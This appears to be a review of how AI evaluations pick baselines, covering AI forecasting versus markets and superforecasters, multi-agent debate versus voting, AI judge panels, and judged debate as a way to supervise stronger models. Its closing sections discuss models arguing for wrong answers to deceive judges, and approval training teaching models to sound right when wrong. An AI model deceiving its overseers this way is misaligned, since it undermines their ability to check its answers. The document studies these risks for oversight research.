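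Two forecasters beat the newer price before the correction, Cassi's system by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which attracted attention by ranking first on largely the same questions. Cassi's lead may be partly luck, since it was picked out after the results were known, and new questions would be a fairer test.

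Some entrants' forecasts stay very close to market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites an earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. High correlations are only weak evidence of copying, though, because half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and accurate forecasters working independently would agree on most of those.

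### Whether a forecast improves on the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still provide information that the market price lacks. Alur and colleagues tested this by taking a weighted average of their system's forecast and the market price, choosing the weights that gave the lowest Brier score. They used 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates per market, for a total of 1,610 questions.

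| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.106 |

The best weights were about one-third for the AI forecast and two-thirds for the market price. Alur and colleagues scored each question using weights fitted on the other questions. The 95% interval for the AI's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, which supports giving the AI at least some weight.

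The result follows from a weighted version of the identity behind the simple average. Let A be the AI's Brier score, B the price's, D the mean squared gap between the two forecasts, and w the weight on the AI:

combined score = wA + (1 − w)B − w(1 − w)D

Giving the AI a small weight improves on the market price whenever the AI's disadvantage, A − B, is smaller than its disagreement with the market, D. The reported scores imply that D was about 0.043, which corresponds to a typical gap of 21 percentage points, while the disadvantage was 0.015.

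This test also accounts for copying. If a system repeats the price, A equals B and D is zero, so the combination gains nothing. If a system adds random noise to the price, its forecasts differ from the price, but the noise worsens its expected score by exactly D, so the combination still gains nothing. The combination can improve only if the system adds information missing from the price or corrects a bias in it. Mixing in a second forecast could correct prices that are systematically too confident or too cautious without adding any information, so the matching baseline is the price after its own rescaling. Forecasts made on different dates for the same market are also not independent, so the effective sample is closer to 322 questions than 1,610.

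On the 76 ForecastBench questions, by contrast, the AI got a weight of 0.87, and the combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI's own 0.075. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to their system there. However, 0.075 is also the score of the version that saw the price in its prompt. If they combined that version with the price, adding the price a second time could contribute little.

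*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that the information frontier models add to a liquid market's price has stayed near zero for two years. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added more than ten times as much as the models. The preprint comes from a little-known group. Because it covers models in general, it doesn't contradict a positive result for one elaborate search system.

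### Parity with superforecasters

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) reports a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. A trading profit compares a forecaster with the market price, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* responded two weeks later with data from the benchmark, which the institute runs. It described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median and reported that Cassi's system was the first to rank above that median on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment than the data questions, where models have an advantage because they can look up figures and base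 rates.

The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in this direction, 41% of the time. This is consistent with parity, but the test could easily miss a real difference because the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions, which count for half of their overall score. On market questions, Cassi's Brier score is better than theirs by about 0.005, while the 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market is 0.034 wide.

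The institute lists most of the weaknesses itself. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The ranking may change as more questions resolve. The intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, replied that the human baseline was a snapshot from July 2024. The forecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. This objection has some merit. In the Good Judgment Project, teams beat the ordinary crowd by about 10%, so a working team would probably have been a stronger baseline. The institute's result shows that AI systems matched the median of people who answered once, but leaves open how they compare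 with a superforecasting team.

The age of the snapshot is also a problem because, as Dominus found, the humans and the AI systems answered entirely different market questions. The benchmark makes them comparable by subtracting the market's own Brier score from each forecaster's, so a lead over the market in 2024 counts the same as an equal lead in 2026. This favors the 2024 humans if markets have since become more accurate, and the AI systems if markets have become less accurate. Dominus also checked whether the humans had an easier mix of questions, but correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006.

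Comparing published scores from different dates is also misleading. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Newly resolved questions had been harder for the market, which lowers everyone's score when it is converted to the index. Comparing the superforecasters' 80.3 in April with Cassi's 76.6 in August would put the humans 3.7 points ahead, but in August they were 1 point behind.

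Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times* on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Its main example is an interest rate cut in September 2025, which they put at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by 0.0064, so a few such cases are weak evidence of who is more accurate.

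The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Good Judgment has objected that repeating the old design would only produce new forecasts that go out of date again. It would prefer people to update their forecasts continuously.

### One model against a crowd's median

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compared a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which already had the benefit of pooling. One reader objected to this and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

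This mismatch puts the AI at a disadvantage, so a model that loses to the median may still be better than a typical superforecaster. The objection is weaker for the systems that reached parity in 2026. Cassi's system pools several models, so comparing it with the superforecasters is closer to comparing two crowds. Describing that result as one AI matching one superforecaster would be misleading.

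Metaculus has run both kinds of comparison on live questions. Its Pro Forecasters, selected for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions as AI bots in the same period. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which a team of ten Pros and a team of ten bots each answered 99 questions. Metaculus pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus had chosen the ten bots by their results on other questions, so the selection did not benefit from hindsight.

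On each yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and −10 means that the bots' probability was about 10% lower. The bot team's averages were:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
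| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The spring result had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, and the summer result had a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Good Judgment's July reply cited the Pros' large leads in these tournaments, but that evidence is now out of date.

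Individual Pros kept their lead over individual bots for longer than the Pro team kept its lead over the bot team. In spring, the two teams were nearly level, but nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. In summer, four did. Pooling may have helped the bots more because their errors differed, while Pros who read one another's forecasts already had some of the benefit. Rankings also add up points over all questions, so a bot that leaves some out falls behind. One bot that answered only 71 of the 99 questions had a higher average score than half of the Pros.

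Tournaments like these avoid two problems with tests on past questions: leaked outcomes and stale human forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, cites the risk of leakage as a reason to distrust claims of parity that rely on such tests. Results are also close in other live contests. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, while the contest was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such contests.

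### A short prompt as the strong-model baseline

Designers of elaborate forecasting systems need to show that the added complexity improves on a strong model with ordinary instructions. Metaculus provides such a baseline in its tournaments. Each of its own bots searches the news, runs a prompt of about 30 lines five times on one model, and submits the pooled answer, so it is a small ensemble of that model's forecasts.

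| Season | Rank of the best single-prompt bot |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4th |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 6th |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1st |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2nd of 96 |
| Autumn 2025 | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 |

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 with the standard prompt beat every specially designed bot in the tournament. Anyone who then claimed that a complicated system improved forecasting would have had to explain why it lost to a single model with a standard prompt. A year later, 17 bots ranked above the best baseline, which used GPT-5.1. Metaculus concludes that bot builders have become better at getting value from the software around the model.

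The baseline's fall from 14th in the second quarter of 2025 to 18th in autumn is not evidence of further progress, because both ranks are just outside the top tenth of the field. Even that position overstates how well the baseline did, since more than 60 of the 173 entrants were other Metaculus bots, many of them using weaker models. Of the 111 outside bots, 17 ranked above the baseline, and some of the other 94 had high averages but answered too few questions to rank well. The choice of field can matter even more. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot whose result could count as 33rd of 1,130 entrants or 33rd of 54 active forecasters.

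Part of the outside bots' lead may come from newer models. Competitors could change models during the season, but Metaculus kept its own bots the same from January to April. Among outside bots whose makers answered a survey, the ten best all used GPT-5.2 or later in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. To measure what the outside bots' software added, Metaculus would need a bot running GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt. But a newer model doesn't guarantee a better score. With the same prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

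The strength of a baseline also depends on how much reasoning the researcher allows. GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 at its standard setting, 6.8 points below its score with high effort. Metaculus compared eight models at both settings, and every model scored better at the higher one. If the settings were equally good, this would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. A system that uses high reasoning effort therefore needs a baseline that also uses high effort.

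The AIA Forecaster shows how much of a system's gain can come from each addition. On 498 ForecastBench questions, OpenAI's o3 alone scored 0.1221, and it was the best off-the-shelf model that Alur and colleagues found for the purpose. Their finished system scored 0.1076:

o3 alone to one run of the system: 0.1221 − 0.1182 = 0.0039  
one run to the average of ten: 0.1182 − 0.1140 = 0.0042  
average of ten to the finished system: 0.1140 − 0.1076 = 0.0064

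Averaging ten runs accounts for 29% of the total gain of 0.0145. The last step includes rescaling, which could also have been applied to a single model. On the 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the whole system's lead over o3 was smaller, at 0.0066.

### How the size of a bot team changes the result

Metaculus also tested how many bots to pool. It ranked them on questions the Pros did not answer, formed teams from the top of that ranking, and scored each team against the Pros. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. A team of four scored best, but the differences among these small teams were well within the noise. Larger teams did worse, and the decline levelled off at around 50 bots.

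The top bot is a fair baseline because Metaculus chose it in advance, based on other questions. A pool of a few good bots scored about 2.5 points higher, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability about 2.5% higher. With 99 questions, the ten-bot team's score was uncertain by about 3.6 points either way. The gain is plausible, and Alur and colleagues' results from averaging repeated runs support it, but the tournament doesn't establish its size.

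Teams of all the bots gave weaker bots the same vote as the best ones. The Metaculus bots also shared a prompt and mostly used the same news service, so their mistakes probably overlapped. In a team of 173, a large share of the bots were in effect repeating similar forecasts.

The pattern was stronger in summer. The combined forecast of the ten bots with the best results on other questions scored −0.26 against the Pros, and the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A new system that scored −5 could claim to beat the pool of all bots by 7 points, but it would be nearly 5 points behind the pool of ten.

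## Multi-agent debate and voting at equal computing cost

Pooling the forecasts of ten bots requires no contact between them. Multi-agent debate adds an exchange of answers before the vote. Most versions follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Ferreira and colleagues, who tested it on 23 small models, describe the steps:

1. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer the question separately.
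2. Each agent receives the other agents' full answers, with an instruction to use them as additional information, and answers again.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The commonest answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Each agent makes one call to the model per round. The agents also have to read, since from the second round on each one receives everybody else's latest answer. For n agents and k rounds, here three of each:

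calls: n × k = 3 × 3 = 9  
answers read: n × (n − 1) × (k − 1) = 3 × 2 × 2 = 12

Ten agents over three rounds make 30 calls and read 180 answers, so the reading grows much faster than the number of calls.

A single call is the wrong baseline for this procedure because it lacks the extra attempts and the vote as well as the exchange between agents. Repeated sampling with a vote, called self-consistency, asks one model the same question nine times and takes the most common answer. Comparing it with a nine-call debate tests whether the exchange works better than using the same number of calls for independent attempts.

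### Twenty-three small models against their own votes

Ferreira and colleagues ran both baselines for every model. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 models for three agents and three rounds.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine | Debate minus one agent | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | +6.6 | −0.3 |
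| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | +5.7 | −2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% | +5.2 | −0.6 |

Debate beat one agent on all four tasks but had no advantage over nine votes. The difference between debate and voting was clearly larger than chance only on CommonsenseQA, where debate did worse (p = 0.011).

A few weak models supplied much of the gain over one agent. On MMLU, four of the 23 models account for more than half of it. A small Llama model scored 49% in debate but 17% alone, below the 25% expected from guessing on these four-choice questions. Without that model, the average gain falls from 6.6 points to 5.5. The single agent was also instructed to double-check its answer, so this baseline is not quite one plain call, and the double-checking may have lowered some scores.

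Choi, Zhu and Li concluded in 2025 that voting alone explains most of the improvement credited to multi-agent debate, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026). Choi, Zhu and Li explain this by treating debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In this model, agents change their answers, but the corrections and new mistakes cancel out on average.

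The agents tested by Ferreira and colleagues did somewhat better, correcting a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoning a right one in 4.0%. The exchange therefore helped, but six additional separate answers helped at least as much as two rounds of revision.

### Choosing which cost to equalise

Two methods that make the same number of calls can differ in tokens, money and waiting time. *The Cost of Consensus* reports what ten agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B, used per problem on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers. In one arm, the agents debated for three rounds. In the other, called self-correction, each agent revised its own answer twice without seeing the others' answers, and then the ten voted. The money row uses the price of reading one token as its unit and assumes that generating a token costs five times as much.

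| Unit | Self-correction | Debate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Generated tokens | 2,336 | 2,428 | 1.04 |
| Money | 14,740 | 27,952 | 1.9 |
| All tokens | 5,396 | 18,240 | 3.4 |

Debate uses as much compute as self-correction by the first measure and more than three times as much by the last. Counting only generated tokens can even favour debate. On GPQA Diamond, the debates were about as accurate as the nine votes but typically generated about 0.6 times as many tokens, because agents that had read other answers finished sooner in later rounds.

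Voting is faster than debate because nine separate answers can run at once, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one to finish. With enough hardware, nine votes take about as long as one call, and a three-round debate takes at least as long as three consecutive calls. On Ferreira and colleagues' workstation, debate took 1.6 times as long as voting.

A comparison of debate and voting should match them on the resource that limits the user. Someone who buys model calls should compare them at equal spending, while someone who has to approve an AI system's actions before they run may care more about waiting time. If the conclusion depends on which resource is matched, the report should give both results.

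Methods with the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens. Hu and colleagues allowed each method up to 960 generated tokens per question. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, a vote of three typically used 26 to 117 tokens, while a debate used 422 to 518. Debate beat the vote by 43.7% to 40.3% with a Llama model, but it also generated several times as much text.

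A token limit can also handicap one arm more than the other. Ferreira and colleagues at first found debate 3.2 points ahead of voting on GPQA Diamond, a lead that was not statistically significant. Their software had mistakenly capped eight reasoning models at 4,096 tokens of thinking, and the separate answers used for voting often hit the cap before reaching a conclusion. Debate suffered less because agents could finish early by building on their peers' answers. With the intended cap of 40,960 tokens, debate trailed by 0.6 points. This error put voting at a disadvantage, unlike the overflowing transcripts described earlier, which had hurt debate. Counting the empty or unreadable answers in each arm would reveal both problems.

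### Revision without an exchange

*The Cost of Consensus* tested the two ten-agent methods on three models. These are the GSM-Hard results:

| Model | Questions | One call | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,017 | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |

With Qwen, debate scored 33.2 points higher than a single call but 2.2 points lower than self-correction. The difference for Llama could be due to chance. With Ministral, debate scored lower than a single call and used more than twice as many tokens as self-correction.

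Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is probably exaggerated, because agents had at most 350 tokens per answer. When the same cap applied to a set of hard MMLU questions, 82.2% of Ministral's debate answers were unusable, because agents wrote longer answers after reading each other's reasoning and hit the limit. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, debate scored 62.0% on those questions and self-correction scored 65.3%. The GSM-Hard test kept the 350-token cap, so cut-off answers may explain much of the 27.6-point gap.

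The Qwen result is more reliable. In a further control, Qwen agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' answers, and the team scored 63.2%, significantly better than debate. So peers' answers helped Qwen no more than unrelated reasoning did. On the hard MMLU questions, debate raised agreement within the Qwen team to 90.1%, compared with 81.7% under self-correction, but accuracy was 6 points lower. The study didn't test a plain vote over 30 separate answers, so it doesn't show how much of self-correction's score came from revising and how much from voting.

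Debate can also leave the answers almost unchanged. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used opinion questions with no right answer and found that agents ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A vote after such a debate is close to a vote on the first answers but uses more compute.

### Results in favour of debate

The best evidence that exchange between agents can justify its extra computation comes from a larger model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 configurations of several methods, mainly on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Llama 3.1 70B. The study matched methods on estimated running time, including the time needed to move the model's weights from memory. In one of the methods, mixture-of-agents, several copies of the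 model write drafts, the next layer of copies receives all the drafts and improves them, and a last copy writes the final answer.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call | | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 drafts, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate beat voting by 1.3 points with eight calls instead of ten. The debate's configuration may partly explain this. Wunderlich and colleagues found that adding agents, up to four, helped more reliably than adding rounds, and nearly all the benefit in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments came from the first exchange. A debate with three agents and three rounds therefore uses a third of its calls on a round that adds little. Both the baseline and the method under test should be run at their best settings.

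The 1.3-point lead is still weak evidence. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although testing both methods on the same questions makes the difference between their scores somewhat less noisy. The table also shows the configurations that turned out to score best. Debate and mixture-of-agents had more chances of a lucky high score because each had two settings to vary and voting had only one. The 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents over voting is harder to attribute to luck.

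Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, found nearly the opposite with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. The two studies define the budget differently. Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a fixed number of tokens for reading and writing together, so every answer an agent read left it fewer tokens for reasoning. At the tightest limit, 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points. For one model on GSM8K, the gap fell below 1 point at 6,000 tokens and stayed near zero up to 32,000. The 93% figure therefore depends heavily on how many settings had tight limits, but under a generous limit debate tied with voting rather than beating it.

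Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute failures of multi-agent debate to the instructions the agents receive. They argue that agents that seek consensus drop useful disagreements, while agents that compete to win mislead the judge. In their collaborative format, two different models discuss a question only if their first answers differ. Each must supply evidence the other missed and accept correct points, and a judge then decides. The judge makes this a hybrid of multi-agent and judged debate.

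They tested the format on finding errors in GPT-4's responses. Their main measure, F2, combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, giving more weight to the first. Over ten repetitions, the format beat the better of its two models by 2.1 to 2.6 points in three of four line-ups and trailed it by 1.5 points in the fourth. At about 14,700 tokens per response, it also beat a vote of 14 answers from either model. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, the format did worse than a single copy.

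A floor baseline makes these gains look much less useful. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so an overseer who flagged every response would catch all the errors and be right 62% of the time:

F2 = 5 × 0.62 × 1 / (4 × 0.62 + 1) = 0.89, or 89 on the paper's scale

The best average F2 score in the main results was 86.3, from GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama 3.1 70B. The pair's published scores imply that 62% to 65% of its flags were correct, hardly better than flagging at random. GPT-4o-mini alone was correct on 64% to 66% of its flags, so the pair improved F2 mainly by flagging more. Llama paired with DeepSeek-R1 worked better. It averaged 78.0 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, compared with 76.8 for flagging everything.

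Chen and colleagues also report that collaboration cut the success rate of harmful requests to 0.27% at eight calls, from 15% and 32% for the two models alone. A system that refuses every request would score 0%, so interpreting the result requires a matching test on harmless requests.

### Mixed teams and diverse first answers

Supporters of debate often expect it to work better among different models. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Overall, though, voting among the same mixed members did at least as well as debate. Three strong models scored 0.4 points higher by debating, and debate among five agents drawn from four models tied with 15 votes. Debate was clearly ahead in one of 20 comparisons by team type and task, by 2.8 points.

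Mixing different models was itself valuable. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points from debate and 16.4 from voting. A vote among copies of one model would be too weak a baseline for such a gain, because it leaves out the benefit of mixing models.

Hu and colleagues found that debate helped most when the first answers were diverse. On the 74 of their 300 MuSiQue questions where three separate answers from Llama all differed, debate corrected 16 of the vote's mistakes and introduced 2 new ones. On the other 226 questions, it introduced four more mistakes than it corrected. The pattern was similar but weaker with Ministral. Voting by default and debating only when all three answers differed scored 45.0% with Llama, compared with 43.7% for always debating, but this difference could be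 due to chance.

When three answers all differ, there is no majority, so "voting" means picking one of them. On the 74 questions where this happened, debate scored 35% and the vote, in effect a single call, scored 16%. A fairer baseline would use the same compute as the debate to generate more separate answers to these questions.

### How many independent votes a group is worth

Voting has limits of its own, because models often make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent votes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' results, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always succeed and fail together. If each vote has variance σ², the average of n votes has variance σ²(1 + ρ(n − 1)) / n. Independent votes would have variance σ² / n, so the group is worth:

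effective votes = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

For nine votes with a correlation of 0.5:

9 / (1 + 0.5 × 8) = 9 / 5 = 1.8

If the correlation ρ between votes is 0.5, a hundred votes are equivalent to 1.98 independent votes, and adding more can never raise this above 1 / ρ = 2. If the correlation is 0.2, nine votes are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and the ceiling is 5. Once a group is near its ceiling, adding a voter with different weaknesses helps more than adding votes from the same source. Researchers can estimate ρ from separate first answers before they run any debate.

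Increasing the number of effective votes helps only if the right answer is the model's most common answer. If c is the share of the model's errors that fall on its most popular wrong answer, the right answer is the most common when the model's accuracy on the question is above c / (1 + c). With four choices and errors spread evenly, c is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%. If all the errors fall on the same wrong choice, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A model that is right 40% of the time would gain from voting in the first case and lose in the second.

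### Panels of AI judges

Several AI judges voting on whether an output is acceptable face the same limits. Ferreira and colleagues used three AI judges to check claims in model-written biographies. The judges were Google's Gemma 3 27B and the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

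| Pair of judges | Kappa, checking the biographies' claims | Kappa, checking for reference facts |
|---|---|---|
| The two OpenAI judges | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemma and the smaller OpenAI judge | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma and the larger OpenAI judge | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Changing the vendor affected agreement between judges much more than a sixfold difference in model size did. A plain average of the three judges would have given OpenAI's models two-thirds of the weight, so Ferreira and colleagues first averaged the two OpenAI judges into one vote. The choice of judge also affected whether assigning personalities to agents appeared to make their biographies less accurate. Gemma's accuracy scores fell by 7.4 points, but neither OpenAI judge's scores fell significantly.

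Kappa can't replace ρ in the formula, because two judges also agree when both are right. The formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors, which can be measured only on items with known answers. By the formula, Kohli's nine judges would be worth two independent votes if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44.

Panels also use more computation than single judges. The panels in *SLMJury* and in Kohli's study needed three and nine times as many judgments, respectively, but at best barely beat the best single judge.

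At equal cost, the single judge could be a stronger model. Suppose three cheap judges are each right 80% of the time, and a stronger judge that costs as much as all three is right 86% of the time. If the cheap judges err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time and the panel wins. Now suppose that they all give the same verdict on half of the items and judge the other half independently. Their correlation is then 0.5, and the panel loses:

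0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8%

In question answering, Wunderlich and colleagues found that a larger model answering once can be more efficient than a smaller one that makes many calls. This may not hold for judging, so anyone proposing a panel should test it on labelled items against both the strongest single judge that the same compute budget allows and repeated votes, using the same compute, from the panel's best member, identified using separate items.

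## Debate before a weaker judge

The AI judges on those panels read an output and vote on it. In judged debate, the judge first hears arguments about the answer. Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. Two copies of a strong model receive a question with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong. Each copy has to defend one of them.
2. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
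3. They reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds, often three.
4. The judge, who is a weaker model or a person, reads the transcript and picks an answer.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. A debate gives the judge several kinds of help, including evidence, a case for each answer, and rebuttals. Each baseline leaves out some of this help, so comparing debate with different baselines measures different things.

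| Baseline | What the judge gets | What debate's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and any candidate answers | Everything the debaters contribute |
| Judge with the answer only | The strong model's answer, without arguments | The effect of arguing about that answer |
| Assigned consultancy | One model's case for an answer set for it, wrong half of the time | The effect of always hearing the right side |
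| Open consultancy | One model's case for the answer it chose | The effect of an opponent |
| Two consultants | Two cases written separately | The effect of debaters answering each other |
| A single critique | The answer and one independent review of it | The effect of further rounds |
| Judge with full access | The source text itself | What the judge loses by getting evidence second-hand (debate usually trails) |
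| Strong model alone | No judge takes part | Whether the judge improves on the debaters' own verdict |

### Early experiments with hidden passages

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debating team, to debate questions about science fiction stories. The human judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the stories. In the consultancy arm, one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. This consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge received as much text as in a debate. Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

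| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The 10-point lead among people was statistically significant (p = 0.04). However, the researchers developed the consultancy arm only in June, four months after the debates began, and the set of debaters changed in between. Some of the difference may come from who took part and how much practice they had.

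Judges nearly always started close to 50%, so a judge working alone would have done little better than guessing. Michael and colleagues estimated that flawed questions limited any judge to about 92.5% accuracy. Human debate, at 84%, therefore covered about four-fifths of the distance from guessing to that limit.

Three of the study's four formats did worse than guessing under its own scoring rule. Judges scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 each time they asked for another round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Human debate averaged −0.89, but the other three formats averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. Judges in those three formats were right at least 74% of the time, so their low scores came partly from overconfidence when they were wrong.

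GPT-4's consultancy score was high partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. As models get better at deception, the consultancy baseline will get weaker, and debate's lead over it could grow even if debates become no more useful.

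In 2024, Khan and colleagues also used stories hidden from the judge, with language models as debaters. They added two direct baselines, a "naive" judge who answered without the story and an "expert" judge who read it. The gap between the two shows how much a debate could gain just by passing on good quotations.

Kenton and colleagues then tested nine tasks, most of them without hidden text. On the text-only tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, the effect of adding a debate depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters.

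Results with newer judges are equally mixed. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Comparing debate only with consultancy could not have shown that debate might make a judge less accurate.

Starting points also matter in before-and-after comparisons. People in Carro and colleagues' debate arm gained 16.3 points and finished at 57.6%, while those in the consultancy arm went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate leads by 18.8 points in change and by 8.9 points in final score. The smaller figure is safer because a group that happens to start low has more mistakes to correct.

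### Why a consultant forced to be wrong is a weak baseline

Suppose a judge accepts whatever the consultant argues 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In assigned consultancy, the consultant is wrong half of the time. In open consultancy it chooses its own answer, and Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions without a hidden source. The same judge would score:

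assigned consultancy: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%  
open consultancy: 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 10% = 77.2%

The judge is equally gullible in both cases, and the 27-point difference comes entirely from how often the consultant is right. If this judge would score 65% alone, assigned consultancy lowers that score by 15 points. A debate that left the judge at 65% could then beat consultancy by 15 points without helping the judge.

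Developers often train models on human approval, which may teach them to sound right when they are wrong. Michael and colleagues forced the consultant to be wrong because they designed assigned consultancy as a worst case of this. The design is a reasonable stand-in for an adviser nobody can trust, but it provides little evidence of how accurate a judge would be with the advice current models normally give.

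Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy in March 2024 in a post about letting untrusted AIs choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues tested it by selecting the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given anyway. They built open debate the same way, with one debater defending its preferred answer and the other opposing it.

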